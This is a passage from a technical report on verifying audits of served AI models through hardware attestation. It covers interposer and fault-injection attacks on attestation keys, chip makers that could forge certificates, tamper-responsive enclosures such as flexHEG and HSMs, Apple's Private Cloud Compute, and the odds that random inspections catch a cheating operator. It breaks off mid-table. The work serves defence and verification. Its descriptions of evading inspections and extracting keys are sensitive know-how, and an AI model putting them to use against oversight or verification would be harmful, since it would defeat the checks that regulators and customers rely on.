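The interposer attacks all use the slot between a server's processor and its removable memory modules. A maker can remove the slot by putting the memory inside the processor's package. *New AMD Versal SoCs Deliver Big Bandwidth Wins Via On-Package LPDDR5X* (Killian, 2026) describes commercial AMD chips that already have fast memory on the package. These chips combine processor cores with circuits that customers can reconfigure, and they aren't the processors that run confidential virtual machines. The drawback of in-package memory for a large server is that the owner can't add more or replace a faulty module.

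The GPUs in AI servers already have a great deal of in-package memory. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips beside the GPU, connected to it by thousands of microscopic wires. Semiconductor Engineering's *Confidential Computing To Secure AI Workloads* describes accelerators that decrypt data only inside their own memory and encrypt it again when it leaves. Anyone who can reach the wires can then read the data in that memory, so its secrecy depends on the package blocking access to them.

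Semiconductor Engineering calls direct probing of HBM "impractical" but reports no test. Such estimates deserve some suspicion, since the TEE.fail attack cost a tiny fraction of what earlier research had predicted. HBM looks much harder to probe, though, because it has no connector to unplug and its wires are far smaller.

For an audit, the main danger is that the operator could change the weights in HBM, where the kernel no longer checks them. But the operator would have to probe every GPU that served the altered model, and stealing one attestation key would be much easier.

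The keys need little memory. Semiconductor Engineering recommends keeping a TEE's critical data and keys in on-chip memory, out of reach of external buses. Storing keys this way may be one reason TEE.fail didn't reach AMD's attestation key, which a separate security processor holds. If Intel's signing programs ran entirely in on-chip memory, an interposer would have none of their traffic to record.

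### Where the chip keeps its secrets

Keys moved onto the chip must still persist when the power is off. Many processors store their root secrets in fuses, which the maker sets permanently during manufacture. According to Johnson and colleagues, each Intel processor has two root keys, one for attestation and one for protecting users' stored data. An attacker has plenty of time to extract a secret from fuses, because it remains there even after the chip has been unpowered for years.

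In March 2026, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies reported extracting a "Global Wrapping Key" from Gemini Lake, an older Intel platform for low-cost computers. A wrapping key encrypts other keys, and a global one is presumably shared by many chips. Intel (2026) replied that the work extended earlier research that Intel had already addressed. The researcher had physical access to machines that lacked current updates and the recommended write protection, and used flaws dating as far back as 2017.

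That reply makes sense for ordinary users, who can install updates. It reassures an auditor less, because an operator that wants the key can choose an old machine and leave it unpatched. The auditor has to reject the whole generation, or at least be sure that a later update gave each machine keys that nobody could compute from the stolen ones.

Some designs don't store a key. Instead, a physically unclonable function (PUF) turns the small manufacturing differences between chips into a number from which the chip derives the key. Some PUFs use memory cells that tend to start as 0 on one chip and 1 on another. A few cells start with different values from one power-up to the next, so the chip corrects these errors before it derives the key. The fuses hold nothing useful when the power is off.

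*Physical integrity* describes a project to build a signing chip on this principle and reports that probing tends to destroy the variations that produce the key. An earlier version called extraction physically impossible, but the author changed the wording after a reader objected. The objection was fair, because the chip has to recreate the key whenever it signs, and an attacker can work on the chip while it is running.

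### Voltage faults, lasers and probes

A processor works correctly only within a certain range of voltages and clock speeds. If the voltage drops briefly at the right moment, the processor may skip a security check or miscalculate, and a faulty signature can reveal the signing key. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, cites two attacks that caused such faults through software. CLKSCREW broke Arm's TrustZone and Plundervolt broke Intel's SGX, both by misusing the processor's own power controls. Makers can lock those controls, but a server's owner can instead replace the circuit that supplies the power.

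Oesch and colleagues distinguish an attacker who has captured a device from one with a laboratory. The first can measure power use and try to induce simple faults. The second can also remove the chip's packaging and put tiny probes on the circuits, so a defence against the first may not work against the second. An AI company that owns its machines should count as a laboratory attacker, because it can easily afford a laboratory.

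Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes a September 2026 laboratory attack on a Raspberry Pi microcontroller. Its debugging access had been permanently disabled, and the chip had detectors for disturbances in its clock and power supply. Transistors give off a little light when they switch, so the researchers used a sensitive microscope to find the part of the chip that controlled debugging. Laser pulses at two nearby points turned debugging access back on. The researchers then reset the chip so that it stopped before its firmware could lock the secret memory, and read out a secret.

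The attack needed about $250,000 of equipment and destructive preparation of the chip. Ledger Donjon tested a revision that Raspberry Pi had released after fixing flaws found in a public hacking contest, so the chip's security had already received attention. A server processor is much more complex and has far smaller transistors, so the same method might not work on it. But a company with thousands of AI servers could easily afford the equipment, and damage to the chip hardly matters if the key is still valid afterwards.

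Designers can make these attacks harder with techniques such as masking, which splits each secret value into random parts so that no single measurement reveals it. Oesch and colleagues cite overheads of around five times for masked neural networks, in a combined measure of chip area and delay. Attestation would need masking only for the signing circuit, which is tiny by comparison, so the overhead shouldn't be an obstacle.

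### Tamper sensors in a commercial chip

AMD announced a stronger physical defence in November 2026. Many modern chips sit face down in their package, which leaves the back of the silicon exposed to infrared light from a microscope or laser that can pass through it. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, AMD's Versal TR devices have a second chip with sensors bonded over the whole back. If someone removes or tampers with the second chip, the device will not start. AMD also added a second kind of glitch detector, which can detect disturbances on two power lines at once, and an ageing sensor as an extra safeguard for keys.

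The protection covers the 2VE3358TR, 2VE3558TR and 2VE3858TR. AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists the intended markets as defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and financial technology. None of the three devices is an EPYC server processor or a data-centre GPU, so the announcement changes nothing for confidential virtual machines.

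AMD's Versal TR shows that a large chip maker can sell sensor-based protection, and that some customers want it. A verifier might be able to use a Versal TR device as a separate security module beside the server, but its report would cover only what the module could detect. AMD would need to build similar sensors into its server processors to protect their attestation keys.

The auditor would also have to test the new devices. In their review, Oesch and colleagues cite Starbleed, an attack on older reconfigurable chips from Xilinx, now part of AMD. It broke both the secrecy and the authenticity of the chips' configuration files, using only the normal configuration interface. They also warn that an attacker might deliberately set off a tamper alarm to shut down a satellite or a heart monitor, but an operator who did this in an audit would only shut down its own server.

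### A maker that signs false certificates

All of these protections guard against the hardware's owner. They don't help if the chip maker certifies a false key, which would break the fifth premise behind a valid report. A maker could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer, certify it as belonging to a genuine processor and give it to the operator, and every check of the certificate chain would still pass.

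Intel could forge a report without issuing a new certificate. Johnson and colleagues write that Intel stores a copy of each processor's root key for attestation and uses it to derive the PCK. For servers with several processors, Intel receives the shared platform keys at registration. Anyone with access to those records could therefore compute the key of an existing server, including one that the verifier had approved. A report forged with that key would have the right processor ID and the original certificate, so the verifier couldn't distinguish it from a real one.

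This partly confirms the suspicion in *Physical integrity* that chip makers keep such secrets. The only stored copy Johnson and colleagues describe is of the root key for attestation, but an audit depends on that key.

Intel could reduce this risk by having each chip generate its own key pair and give out only the public half. Intel could then no longer copy a real key, though it could still certify a false one. If it also published every certificate in a public log, as certificate authorities do for websites, a false certificate would leave a record. A verifier that had noted each server's public key could look for unexplained replacements. Gloria Z suggests requiring keys from several parties, so that no single company could forge a report.

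A physical unclonable function (PUF) can prevent the maker from keeping a copy of the key, but somebody still has to confirm that a given public key came from a real chip.

The maker could also hide a circuit that releases a key when the chip receives a particular input. This might take only a few hundred extra transistors in a server processor that has tens of billions. Normal testing wouldn't find the circuit unless somebody tried that input. Engineers can grind down a chip layer by layer and compare it with the design, but this destroys the chip, and they learn little about the others. The factory can also make a transistor behave differently by changing the impurities in its silicon, which doesn't alter the wiring.

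Gloria Z points out that if an auditor inspects the factory, everyone else has to trust the auditor instead of the manufacturer. That may be acceptable inside one country, where people already rely on inspectors to check aircraft and medicines.

### What open designs can and can't prove

Anyone can examine an open design. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root of trust, the small part of a system that holds its identity and checks the first software to run. Caliptra is a similar design meant to go inside data-centre chips. Gloria Z also mentions the chip company Tropic Square and notes that some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks.

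An open root of trust would let auditors check how the chip creates its key and whether anyone could retrieve it. But it covers only a small part of the processor, and the interposer attacks mostly exploit parts that OpenTitan and Caliptra don't replace. Even a chip with a perfect open root of trust would be vulnerable to DDRop if its memory controller couldn't detect old data.

Published plans also don't prove that the factory followed them. *Physical integrity* describes the Trustless TEE Initiative, which aims to combine open silicon with IRIS, a method for inspecting chips without destroying them. IRIS takes infrared pictures through the back of the silicon. Infrared light is too coarse to show the individual transistors of an advanced processor, so IRIS works best for finding larger changes or inspecting simple chips with bigger features.

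Inspection also conflicts with tamper protection. AMD's extra chip blocks an attacker's view of the back of the silicon, and it would probably block an inspector's infrared camera too. A maker that wanted both might have to let inspectors photograph the silicon before the extra chip is bonded on top. The inspectors would then need a way to confirm that the finished product contained the same piece of silicon.

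The Trustless TEE Initiative is still far from a product. Its signing chip, based on a PUF, is a four-year programme, and its full TEE needs a feasibility study before anyone starts building it. *Physical integrity* describes this as the only route to hardware that needs no trusted maker or cloud, but estimates that it will take years and cost millions of dollars. A signing chip is probably the more useful near-term goal for audits, because it is simple enough to inspect and would protect the most valuable key.

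### Why rival states need more than a regulator does

A domestic regulator can accept a good deal of trust in the chip maker. If Intel helped one customer cheat, it would risk its whole confidential computing business, and the regulator's government could prosecute the company. Collusion is more likely if the maker owns part of the AI company or depends on its orders, but the regulator can demand documents about that relationship and question employees under oath.

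An inspector from a rival state has none of these powers. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so a Chinese inspector in an American data centre would rely on root keys that the US government might be able to use. An American inspector would have the same objection to a Chinese maker's certificates. Gloria Z thinks collusion and secret backdoors are plausible when national security or trillions of dollars are at stake, and that relying only on makers from one country is probably unacceptable.

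Each state could add its own root-of-trust chip to the server, and the verifier could require signatures from both chips. Forging a report would then take both states' keys. But each side would worry that the other's chip was spying on it, so both would want an open design they could inspect. Gloria Z is fairly hopeful about this, because parties that distrust each other often end up sharing security-critical components, as they do with encryption algorithms.

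The two chips would still depend on the server's processor for measurements of the software in its memory. If that processor came from one of the two countries and couldn't detect old data, a state that owned the machine could give both chips the same false measurement to sign.

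## Enclosures that reveal tampering or destroy keys

Processors with safer memory are years away, but a verifier could already enclose existing servers to make their memory harder to reach. An interposer has to sit between the processor and its memory modules, so an enclosure that keeps the owner out of the server also prevents the owner from installing one. Banks have used such enclosures for decades to protect small devices. A GPU server is harder to seal because it gives off far more heat, needs more cables and breaks down more often.

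### Resistance, evidence and response

A tamper-resistant device is hard to get into. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) gives bank safes and resin-filled circuit boards as examples. If a server's memory were encased in hard resin, fitting an interposer might take days instead of minutes, but an operator that owns the building has that much time.

A tamper-evident device keeps a lasting trace of any intrusion. A numbered seal across a server's lid is easy to cut, and it works only if somebody honest later examines it and can tell the original from a replacement.

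A tamper-responsive device destroys its keys or disables itself when somebody breaks in. It needs sensors and its own power supply because it has to react during the intrusion. For example, a bank's key-storage module might erase its keys when a thief drills into it, so that the thief can't steal them.

Proposals for AI hardware often use "tamper-proof" more loosely. O'Gara and colleagues, for instance, use "tamper proofing" for any combination of measures that hinder, detect or respond to an attack.

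### Which kind an audit needs

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose adding a monitoring processor and a protective enclosure to AI chips, a combination they call flexHEG. They think tamper evidence is enough to verify what a chip has done, but that promises about what it will do need a tamper response.

An audit mostly detects tampering after it has happened. Suppose an inspector checks every seal once a quarter, and the operator breaks one in January, steals the attestation key and forges reports until the inspector returns in April. The inspector then knows that reports since the last visit may be false, and the regulator can punish the company. The threat of punishment may deter a covert adversary, but a company that doesn't mind being caught in April will already have achieved what it wanted, and customers will have relied on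 forged reports for up to three months. To prevent this, the enclosure has to destroy the key during the break-in.

Under Petrie and Aarne's standard, evidence is sufficient if nobody could secretly tamper with a large number of devices. That makes sense for a limit on training, because the operator would have to free many chips from monitoring to break it. It is too weak for attestation, where one key can sign for a whole fleet. An inspector who examines 100 of 1,000 servers at random has an over 99% chance of finding at least one opened server if the operator has opened 50, but only a 10% chance if it has opened one. A verifier that relies on seals therefore has to check every server on its list.

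On existing Intel processors, a tamper response can't erase the secrets in the chip's fuses from which the certified key, the PCK, is derived. An operator could therefore break in, trigger the response and still extract the key afterwards. The enclosure would have to destroy the processor or contain a separate signing chip with an erasable key. With a separate chip, the verifier would accept a report only if it had both signatures. The operator might still forge Intel's signature, but the break-in would have erased the key needed for the other.

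### Hardware security modules

A hardware security module (HSM) stores cryptographic keys, such as those a bank uses to check PINs, and uses them without revealing them. In *Can't touch this*, Götte and Scheuermann describe an HSM as a computer that constantly monitors itself for physical attacks and destroys its data if it detects one. Unlike a smartcard, it is always powered, and it also loses its data if the power fails. The bank's administrators can use the keys but shouldn't be able to copy them, even though the module is in the bank's own data centre.

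In the classic design, a sheet with fine, winding conductive tracks surrounds the whole circuit board. A circuit inside continuously measures the tracks' resistance. Drilling through the sheet will probably cut a track or connect two, which changes the resistance and sets off an alarm. The module keeps its keys in memory that holds data only while it has power, so the alarm can erase them almost instantly. A battery keeps the memory and the alarm running when somebody unplugs the module. Other sensors detect extreme cold, which can preserve data in unpowered memory, and unusual voltages, which might disable the alarm.

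FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels. Level 4 requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction and immediately erases unprotected keys. It also requires protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures. Staat and colleagues compare two products certified under the previous version, FIPS 140-2. The module used by Amazon's key management service, at Level 3, has a hard metal case and a switch that erases the keys when someone removes the cover. IBM's 4767, at Level 4, has a mesh and sensors for voltage and temperature. The mesh is designed to detect drilling through the side of the case, which a cover switch might miss.

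Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with a Level 4 rating, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. One Private Machines product is a whole server, which HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, a vendor's listing, describes as the first cloud-ready server with Level 4 certification under FIPS 140-2. According to NIST's *Certificate #3932*, tampering with the enclosure of a related module, the ENFORCER R1, immediately erases its keys. In September 2025, the ENFORCER R2 was awaiting review under FIPS 140-3, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. So companies already seal ordinary computers at this level, although sealing a server full of AI chips is a much bigger job.

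Cheaper devices have done worse. Staat and colleagues cite researchers who used needles to get past the tamper protection of two payment terminals and could then extract card data and PINs. A payment terminal is a closer comparison for an audit than a bank's HSM, because a dishonest shopkeeper controls the terminal and profits from breaking it, while a bank wants its HSM to stay secure and mainly worries about rogue employees.

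Nobody has publicly broken the current Level 4 devices, though Petrie and Aarne note that an older IBM coprocessor was broken. The lack of public attacks is fairly weak evidence of security, because manufacturers keep their designs secret and few outsiders have tested them. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities* that FIPS 140-3 was not written with state attackers explicitly in mind.

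The battery is another weakness. Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, argue that a battery can't supply enough power for very sensitive measurements, and that it makes a device harder to store and ship. They favour enclosures that work as physically unclonable functions, which derive the key from the mesh itself. A hole changes the mesh and so destroys the key, even if the device was off at the time. But heat and age also change the mesh slightly. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) explains that the device has to tolerate those changes without also tolerating a careful attack. Deriving the key can take seconds, according to Petrie and Aarne, so such an enclosure may still need active sensors to react to a fast attack while the device is running.

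### Radio waves and rotating meshes

A mesh around a whole server would be expensive and delicate, and nobody could open and reseal it for repairs. Staat and colleagues tested radio waves as an alternative. Antennas in a closed metal case send a signal that bounces off everything inside before other antennas receive it. The system stores one measurement as a reference and raises an alarm when a later one differs too much. To avoid detection, an intruder would have to cancel out their tools' effect on all the overlapping reflections, which the researchers consider practically infeasible.

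The researchers drilled a grid of holes in a server's lid and had a robot push a 1 mm thick needle 40 mm into the case repeatedly over ten days, while the fans ran and changes in workload moved the processor's temperature by more than 20°C. They set the alarm threshold so that normal operation never triggered it. At that setting, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, and cheap radio chips detected it at 90 to 108.

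An interposer is much larger than a needle, so even the cheap version would probably detect one. But the prototype was less sensitive near the case walls, and the researchers did not test a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire. A follow-up, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), adds a panel that can change how it reflects radio waves.

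After a repair, the radio system can store a new reference, which is a big practical advantage over a mesh. This is also a risk in an audit, because an operator who could store a new reference on its own could install an interposer first, and the system would then treat the interposer as normal. Only the verifier should be able to approve a new reference.

Götte and Scheuermann's *Inertial HSMs Thwart Advanced Physical Attacks* (2021) proposes spinning the mesh around the device at high speed. An attacker then has to get through a moving mesh, and ordinary motion sensors detect any attempt to stop it. The mesh can therefore be coarser and cheaper. Staat and colleagues put the speed at more than 500 revolutions per minute. The design would probably suit a small signing module better than a server, whose thick power cables and cooling pipes would have to get past the spinning part.

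### Heat, cables, repairs and false alarms

One NVIDIA B200 GPU can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so eight in one server can give off nearly 10 kilowatts. An air-cooled enclosure has to let air through without letting tools through. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam with no straight path into the case, combined with radio measurements that would detect a change in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall, so no pipe has to cross it. A very thin enclosure could also fit between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to conduct heat extremely well.

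The enclosure also needs openings for cables. Data that leaves it needs encryption, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100 GPU's traffic with its neighbours would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. An operator could use the power cable to disturb the voltage inside, which encryption can't prevent, so the enclosure would have to filter the supply and detect glitches.

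Repairs get harder as the enclosure gets bigger. If each GPU had a 5% chance per year of needing attention, the yearly chance that at least one would need it would be 34% in an enclosure with 8 GPUs and 98% in one with 72. The operator could install spare GPUs and leave broken ones in place. Petrie and Aarne think this would work better in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's grids of TPUs, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

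The last practical problem is false alarms. If each of 1,000 enclosures gave one every ten years on average, the verifier would see about two a week. If every false alarm destroyed the processors inside the enclosure, the company would lose about a hundred servers a year. If it erased only the enclosure's own key, the server would remain intact but would need an inspection before the verifier accepted its reports again. An audit only has to stop false reports, so erasing the key is enough. Even then, if false alarms were frequent, a dishonest operator could more easily pass off a failed break-in as one of them.

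### The flexHEG design

The flexHEG proposal combines two parts that different organisations could build. The Guarantee Processor is a small, open-source processor that observes what the AI chip does and signs statements about it. The Secure Enclosure protects the processor and the chip from tampering. An earlier sketch, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), suggested a mesh, like those in FIPS 140 devices, that would disable the chip if it detected an intrusion.

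In the version that Petrie and Aarne prefer, the Guarantee Processor sits on the data path into and out of the AI chip, probably in the network card. It can then monitor all traffic between servers without relying on the AI chip to report it. For a model audit, a much simpler processor might be enough. It could check that a report comes from the CPU in the same enclosure and add its own signature. The software in the confidential virtual machine would still check the weights.

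A tamper-evident enclosure would use seals, locks and cameras, and probably wouldn't need a battery. A tamper-responsive one would use a mesh or radio measurements, with several independent sensors so that an attacker couldn't disable the alarm at a single point. If the aim is to keep secrets, it would respond to tampering by erasing data and keys. Each chip would also send a regular "all OK" signal, and inspectors would investigate any chip that stopped sending it. If the aim is to prevent future misuse, the response has to disable the chip permanently, for example with excess voltage or built-in elements that change irreversibly.

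Petrie and Aarne estimate the work as follows:

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2 to 10 |
| Guarantee Processor | 12 to 44 |
| Reliable log of the AI chips' computations | about 24 |
| Automatic checks of that log | 14 or more |

They expect the whole programme to cost $10 million to $100 million. The enclosure could be ready within one to three years, and the full system within two to four if integration goes smoothly. The estimate for the enclosure looks low because it covers only adapting existing seals and cameras to data centres. A tamper-responsive enclosure that could resist a state would be a separate project, which has no estimate. An audit of served weights probably wouldn't need the last two projects in the table, which are meant to detect things like hidden training runs.

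The think tank IFP also supports adding a tamper-proof enclosure and a guarantee processor to AI chips, because purely cryptographic proofs still require an extremely large amount of computation for AI. Experiments have covered only parts of the design. An early prototype measured an AI chip's power use, and BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reports tests of physically destroying a GPU in response to tampering. Neither included an enclosure that detects a break-in.

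### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues describe a more ambitious device, a secure weight module, which would store a model's weights and do all the computation on them inside one sealed box. Its only connection to the outside would be a narrow inference interface that takes in prompts and returns answers. The industry and government experts the researchers consulted ranked the module eighth in importance among AI security priorities.

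The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers. Its memory for weights could be written only once, and fixed pathways would keep weights out of the separate area for prompts, intermediate results and answers. An independent monitor would raise a fault if the chip tried to execute an invalid operation.

Gekker and colleagues mainly want to stop thieves. Even a perfectly sealed module would reveal something about the weights through its answers, because someone who collected enough answers could train an imitation. The researchers call this an open problem. A version for audits could ignore it, since the operator already owns the weights.

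The single write is more useful here. If the module hashed the weights as it stored them, the operator couldn't replace them after the check, and if the design had no input for adapters, the operator couldn't add those either. The module would also have to sign each answer or encrypt it for the customer. Otherwise, the operator could replace the answer with one from another model before it reached the customer.

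The drawback is that the full module is several years away, by Gekker and colleagues' estimate. They report that leading firms expect to need 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance against states. Much of the difficulty is in the chip, because existing HSMs contain fairly simple circuits, while this module would need a powerful AI processor that only runs inference. Gekker and colleagues suggest keeping any performance loss below 10%. An enclosure around existing servers would rely on more complicated software but could be ready much sooner.

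### Chip, server, rack or building

Designers can draw the protective boundary around anything from one chip to a data centre:

| Boundary | What it protects | What crosses it | How repairs work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | keys and circuits in one package | data to external memory and other chips, power, heat | technicians replace the chip |
| Server | processors, memory modules and the links between them | network data, power, air or coolant | technicians swap the whole server, or open it under supervision |
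| Rack | many servers and their cables | network data, power, coolant | spare servers take over from broken ones |
| Building | all the equipment | staff, spare parts, network data, power, coolant | technicians work inside under observation |

A chip-sized enclosure is the hardest to attack, since an intruder might need a focused ion beam, but it leaves a CPU's external memory exposed to interposers. With existing processors, the enclosure therefore has to include the memory modules.

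Larger enclosures are easier to design because they don't have to fit a particular chip, and a rack-sized one could suit several generations of hardware. But they have more surface to defend, and one successful break-in exposes everything inside. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers the protection of model weights, asks for shielded racks and for entrances that stop anyone from following an authorised person inside. These are good measures against spies, but they don't constrain an operator that holds the keys to the racks and decides who is authorised.

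For an audit, it may be best to enclose only the CPUs, their memory and a small signing chip rather than the whole server. The attestation key, the connection key and the record of what software loaded are all on the CPU side, and the CPU encrypts its traffic with the GPUs. The enclosure would keep out the known interposers. Most of the heat would stay outside it, and technicians could replace a GPU without breaking a seal. The operator could still attack the GPUs, for example through the unencrypted links between them in Hopper servers, but it would have to do so on every server that ran the wrong model.

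### An owner who can practise

If the enclosures are sold on the open market, the owner can buy identical ones and practice opening them in private, ruining as many as it needs to before it opens a server on the verifier's list. Seals are especially vulnerable to this, and Petrie and Aarne mention that people can apparently defeat some seals from the Cold War.

Practice helps the owner less if every enclosure is different. When the key depends on the mesh's manufacturing variations, the owner can learn where to drill from a practice unit but can't copy the key from it, and a slip on the real unit destroys the key. But if the owner finds a way in during practice that the sensors don't detect, that method will probably work on every unit.

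The verifier could also control the supply of enclosures and demand the remains of any that fail. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that rival blocs could each build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give each bloc a strong reason to make them hard to defeat. Alternatively, each bloc could contribute one of two nested enclosures. Aarne and Petrie think overhead could acceptably rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. They doubt that commercial designs would be good enough for treaties between rival blocs, because chip companies rush products to market and buyers can't easily judge how secure those products are.

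A verifier can also practise attacking the enclosure, and Petrie and Aarne recommend that outside teams try to break it before anyone deploys it. A verifier that gave such a team unlimited units and several months would at least learn roughly what an attack costs and how often it fails.

Even a well-practised attack may sometimes fail. Suppose it works nine times out of ten and otherwise sets off the alarm. An operator that needs only one key has a 90% chance of getting it unnoticed, which is far too high for an audit. But if the operator has to open 100 servers, its chance of opening them all without an alarm is about 0.003%. The verifier can push the operator towards needing many keys by limiting how many connections each listed processor may sign for, so that one stolen key can't cover the whole fleet.

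## Guarding, inspecting and tracking the machines

An operator that can practise on identical enclosures may eventually open one without setting off the alarm. A verifier would therefore like to know who goes near the servers from the day they leave the factory. That takes people, cameras and records more than new chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access to data centres can often make up for verification technology that isn't ready, and that inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras immediately. But the company under suspicion owns the building and its power supply, and employs most of the staff.

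### Records from factory to rack

A chain of custody is a record of who has held an object at every moment since a trusted starting point. Each time a server changes hands, the person handing it over and the person receiving it both sign a record of its serial numbers, its seal number and the time. The chain breaks if at any time nobody the verifier trusts is responsible for the server. Someone with the TEE.fail equipment could extract a key during one night in an unguarded warehouse, and every later entry in the record could still be accurate.

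Vendors already supply some of the necessary records. In a project by NIST, the US standards agency, they store information about a computer's components inside the computer, and buyers use it to check that the parts are genuine. The check is meant to protect honest buyers from counterfeits and tampering, but in an audit the buyer is the suspect, so the verifier's own staff would have to run it. It should reveal a swapped processor, but it might miss an interposer, because the genuine memory module behind it can still return the correct identifying information.

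If someone photographs or X-rays the circuit boards before sealing the server, inspectors can later use those images to check for anything added between a memory module and its slot. Inspectors could also buy a few servers of the same model through a channel the operator can't influence, and keep them for comparison.

### How Apple brings a server into service

Apple runs the closest existing system to what a verifier would need. Private Cloud Compute (PCC), introduced in 2024, answers AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple designed the original servers and their chips, and it writes the software, yet it promises that even its own staff can't read what users send. The threat model in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* includes a highly skilled attacker with physical access to a server, an attacker Intel and AMD exclude from theirs. Apple accepts that such an attacker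 might defeat some of the chip's protections. It tries to make large attacks expensive and easy to notice, and to prevent small ones from reaching a chosen user's data.

At the factory, Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them. It then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's keys, which derive from a secret in the chip's security processor. Users' devices will not send data to a server without a valid certificate.

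Ernst & Young, an accounting firm hired by Apple, examined these controls and concluded in its *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) that they were effective throughout the year to April 30, 2026. Apple issues the certificates in ceremonies that may cover thousands of servers at once. Members of three separate Apple teams must take part, and each server must pass five checks. The ceremony also includes controls to confirm that Apple's offline signing devices have issued no certificates at any other time. Without those controls, someone at Apple could certify a key that belonged to no real server.

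The examination covers less than a model audit would need. Some PCC servers are in buildings run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, and Ernst & Young did not evaluate those companies' physical security. Apple reviews reports from the companies' own auditors once a year and expects the companies to keep camera images of the entrances to server areas for 90 days. When Ernst & Young signed its report on June 25, 2026, a site that kept images for only 90 days would have had none for checking a suspicious visit before late March. Ernst & Young also gives no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services. It addresses the report to Apple, Apple's enterprise customers and members of an Apple research programme, and other readers have to agree not to rely on it.

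In June 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, an append-only ledger lists all the Google hardware in the fleet, so nobody can quietly rewrite the list. For components that could leak users' data, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key alone should not be enough to forge it. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Google's Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add that the two companies developed open-source software for the layer beneath the virtual machines so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview and publish an updated security guide later in the year.

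Only Apple approves the software, but it no longer owns the servers, so an auditor of Apple would gain a lot. The same is true for an auditor of any company that rents from an independent cloud. An auditor of Google would gain less, because Google guards the building and makes one of the security chips.

### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can test PCC's software thoroughly. Apple publishes the software image of every production release and records its measurements in a public log from which it can't secretly remove entries. Users' devices accept only servers whose measurements match the log. Researchers can also run a slightly modified version of the software on a Mac. Amir (2026) reports in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* that the security researcher Drinor Selmanaj found a flaw that let an attacker write files with full administrator rights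 and redirect the service's telemetry. Apple paid him $150,000, which suggests that it takes outside scrutiny of the software seriously.

Apple offers nothing comparable for the hardware. Outsiders can't pick a server at random and compare it with its factory images, and they can't look through the cameras. They have to trust Apple's description, an observer Apple presumably chose, and accountants Apple hired. That may be enough for a user who mainly worries about hackers and rogue employees, but it wouldn't be enough for a regulator that suspected Apple itself.

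A regulator could take over parts of Apple's process without redesigning it. The regulator could keep its own copy of the factory images and send its own observer. It could also hold one of the keys needed for the certificate ceremony, so Apple couldn't certify a server alone.

Another of PCC's protections would help less against an operator that owns the hardware. Apple hides users' identities from the system that distributes requests, so an attacker who has compromised one server sees only a small share of the requests and can't target a particular person. But an operator that serves an unapproved model usually doesn't care which customers get it.

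### How much random inspections find

Suppose an operator has fitted interposers to 10 of its 1,000 servers, and inspectors open 100 servers that they choose at random. They find nothing only if all ten are among the 900 that they leave closed. Their chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (900/1000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991) ≈ 65%

If the interposers stay in place and the inspectors draw a new sample each time, three rounds have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The result depends heavily on how many servers the operator has altered:

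| Altered servers among 1,000 | One round of 100 inspections | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 27% |
| 3 | 27% | 61% |
| 10 | 65% | 96% |
| 30 | 96% | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every interposer in the servers they inspect. If they missed half of them, one round of inspection against ten altered servers would succeed only about 40% of the time. Inspection also works only if the operator cannot find out which servers are in the sample in time to act on it. To ensure this, the inspectors could draw the server numbers on site and let nobody touch a machine until they have finished.

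Sampling works badly against an operator that needs only one server. Inspectors would need 22 monthly visits, or almost two years, to have a 90% chance of finding it. Opening all 1,000 servers at half an hour each would take one inspector about twelve weeks.

The operator can also remove the interposer after copying a key. Suppose the device is in one server for a single day of the year, and inspectors come on 12 random days and open 100 of the site's 1,000 servers each time. Their chance of finding it is 12/365 × 1/10, or about 0.3%. If the operator waits until they have left to install it, the chance is zero. Later visits will find nothing unless the intrusion left a trace, such as a broken seal.

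So the right kind of monitoring depends on what an attack leaves behind:

| Attack | What stays behind | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
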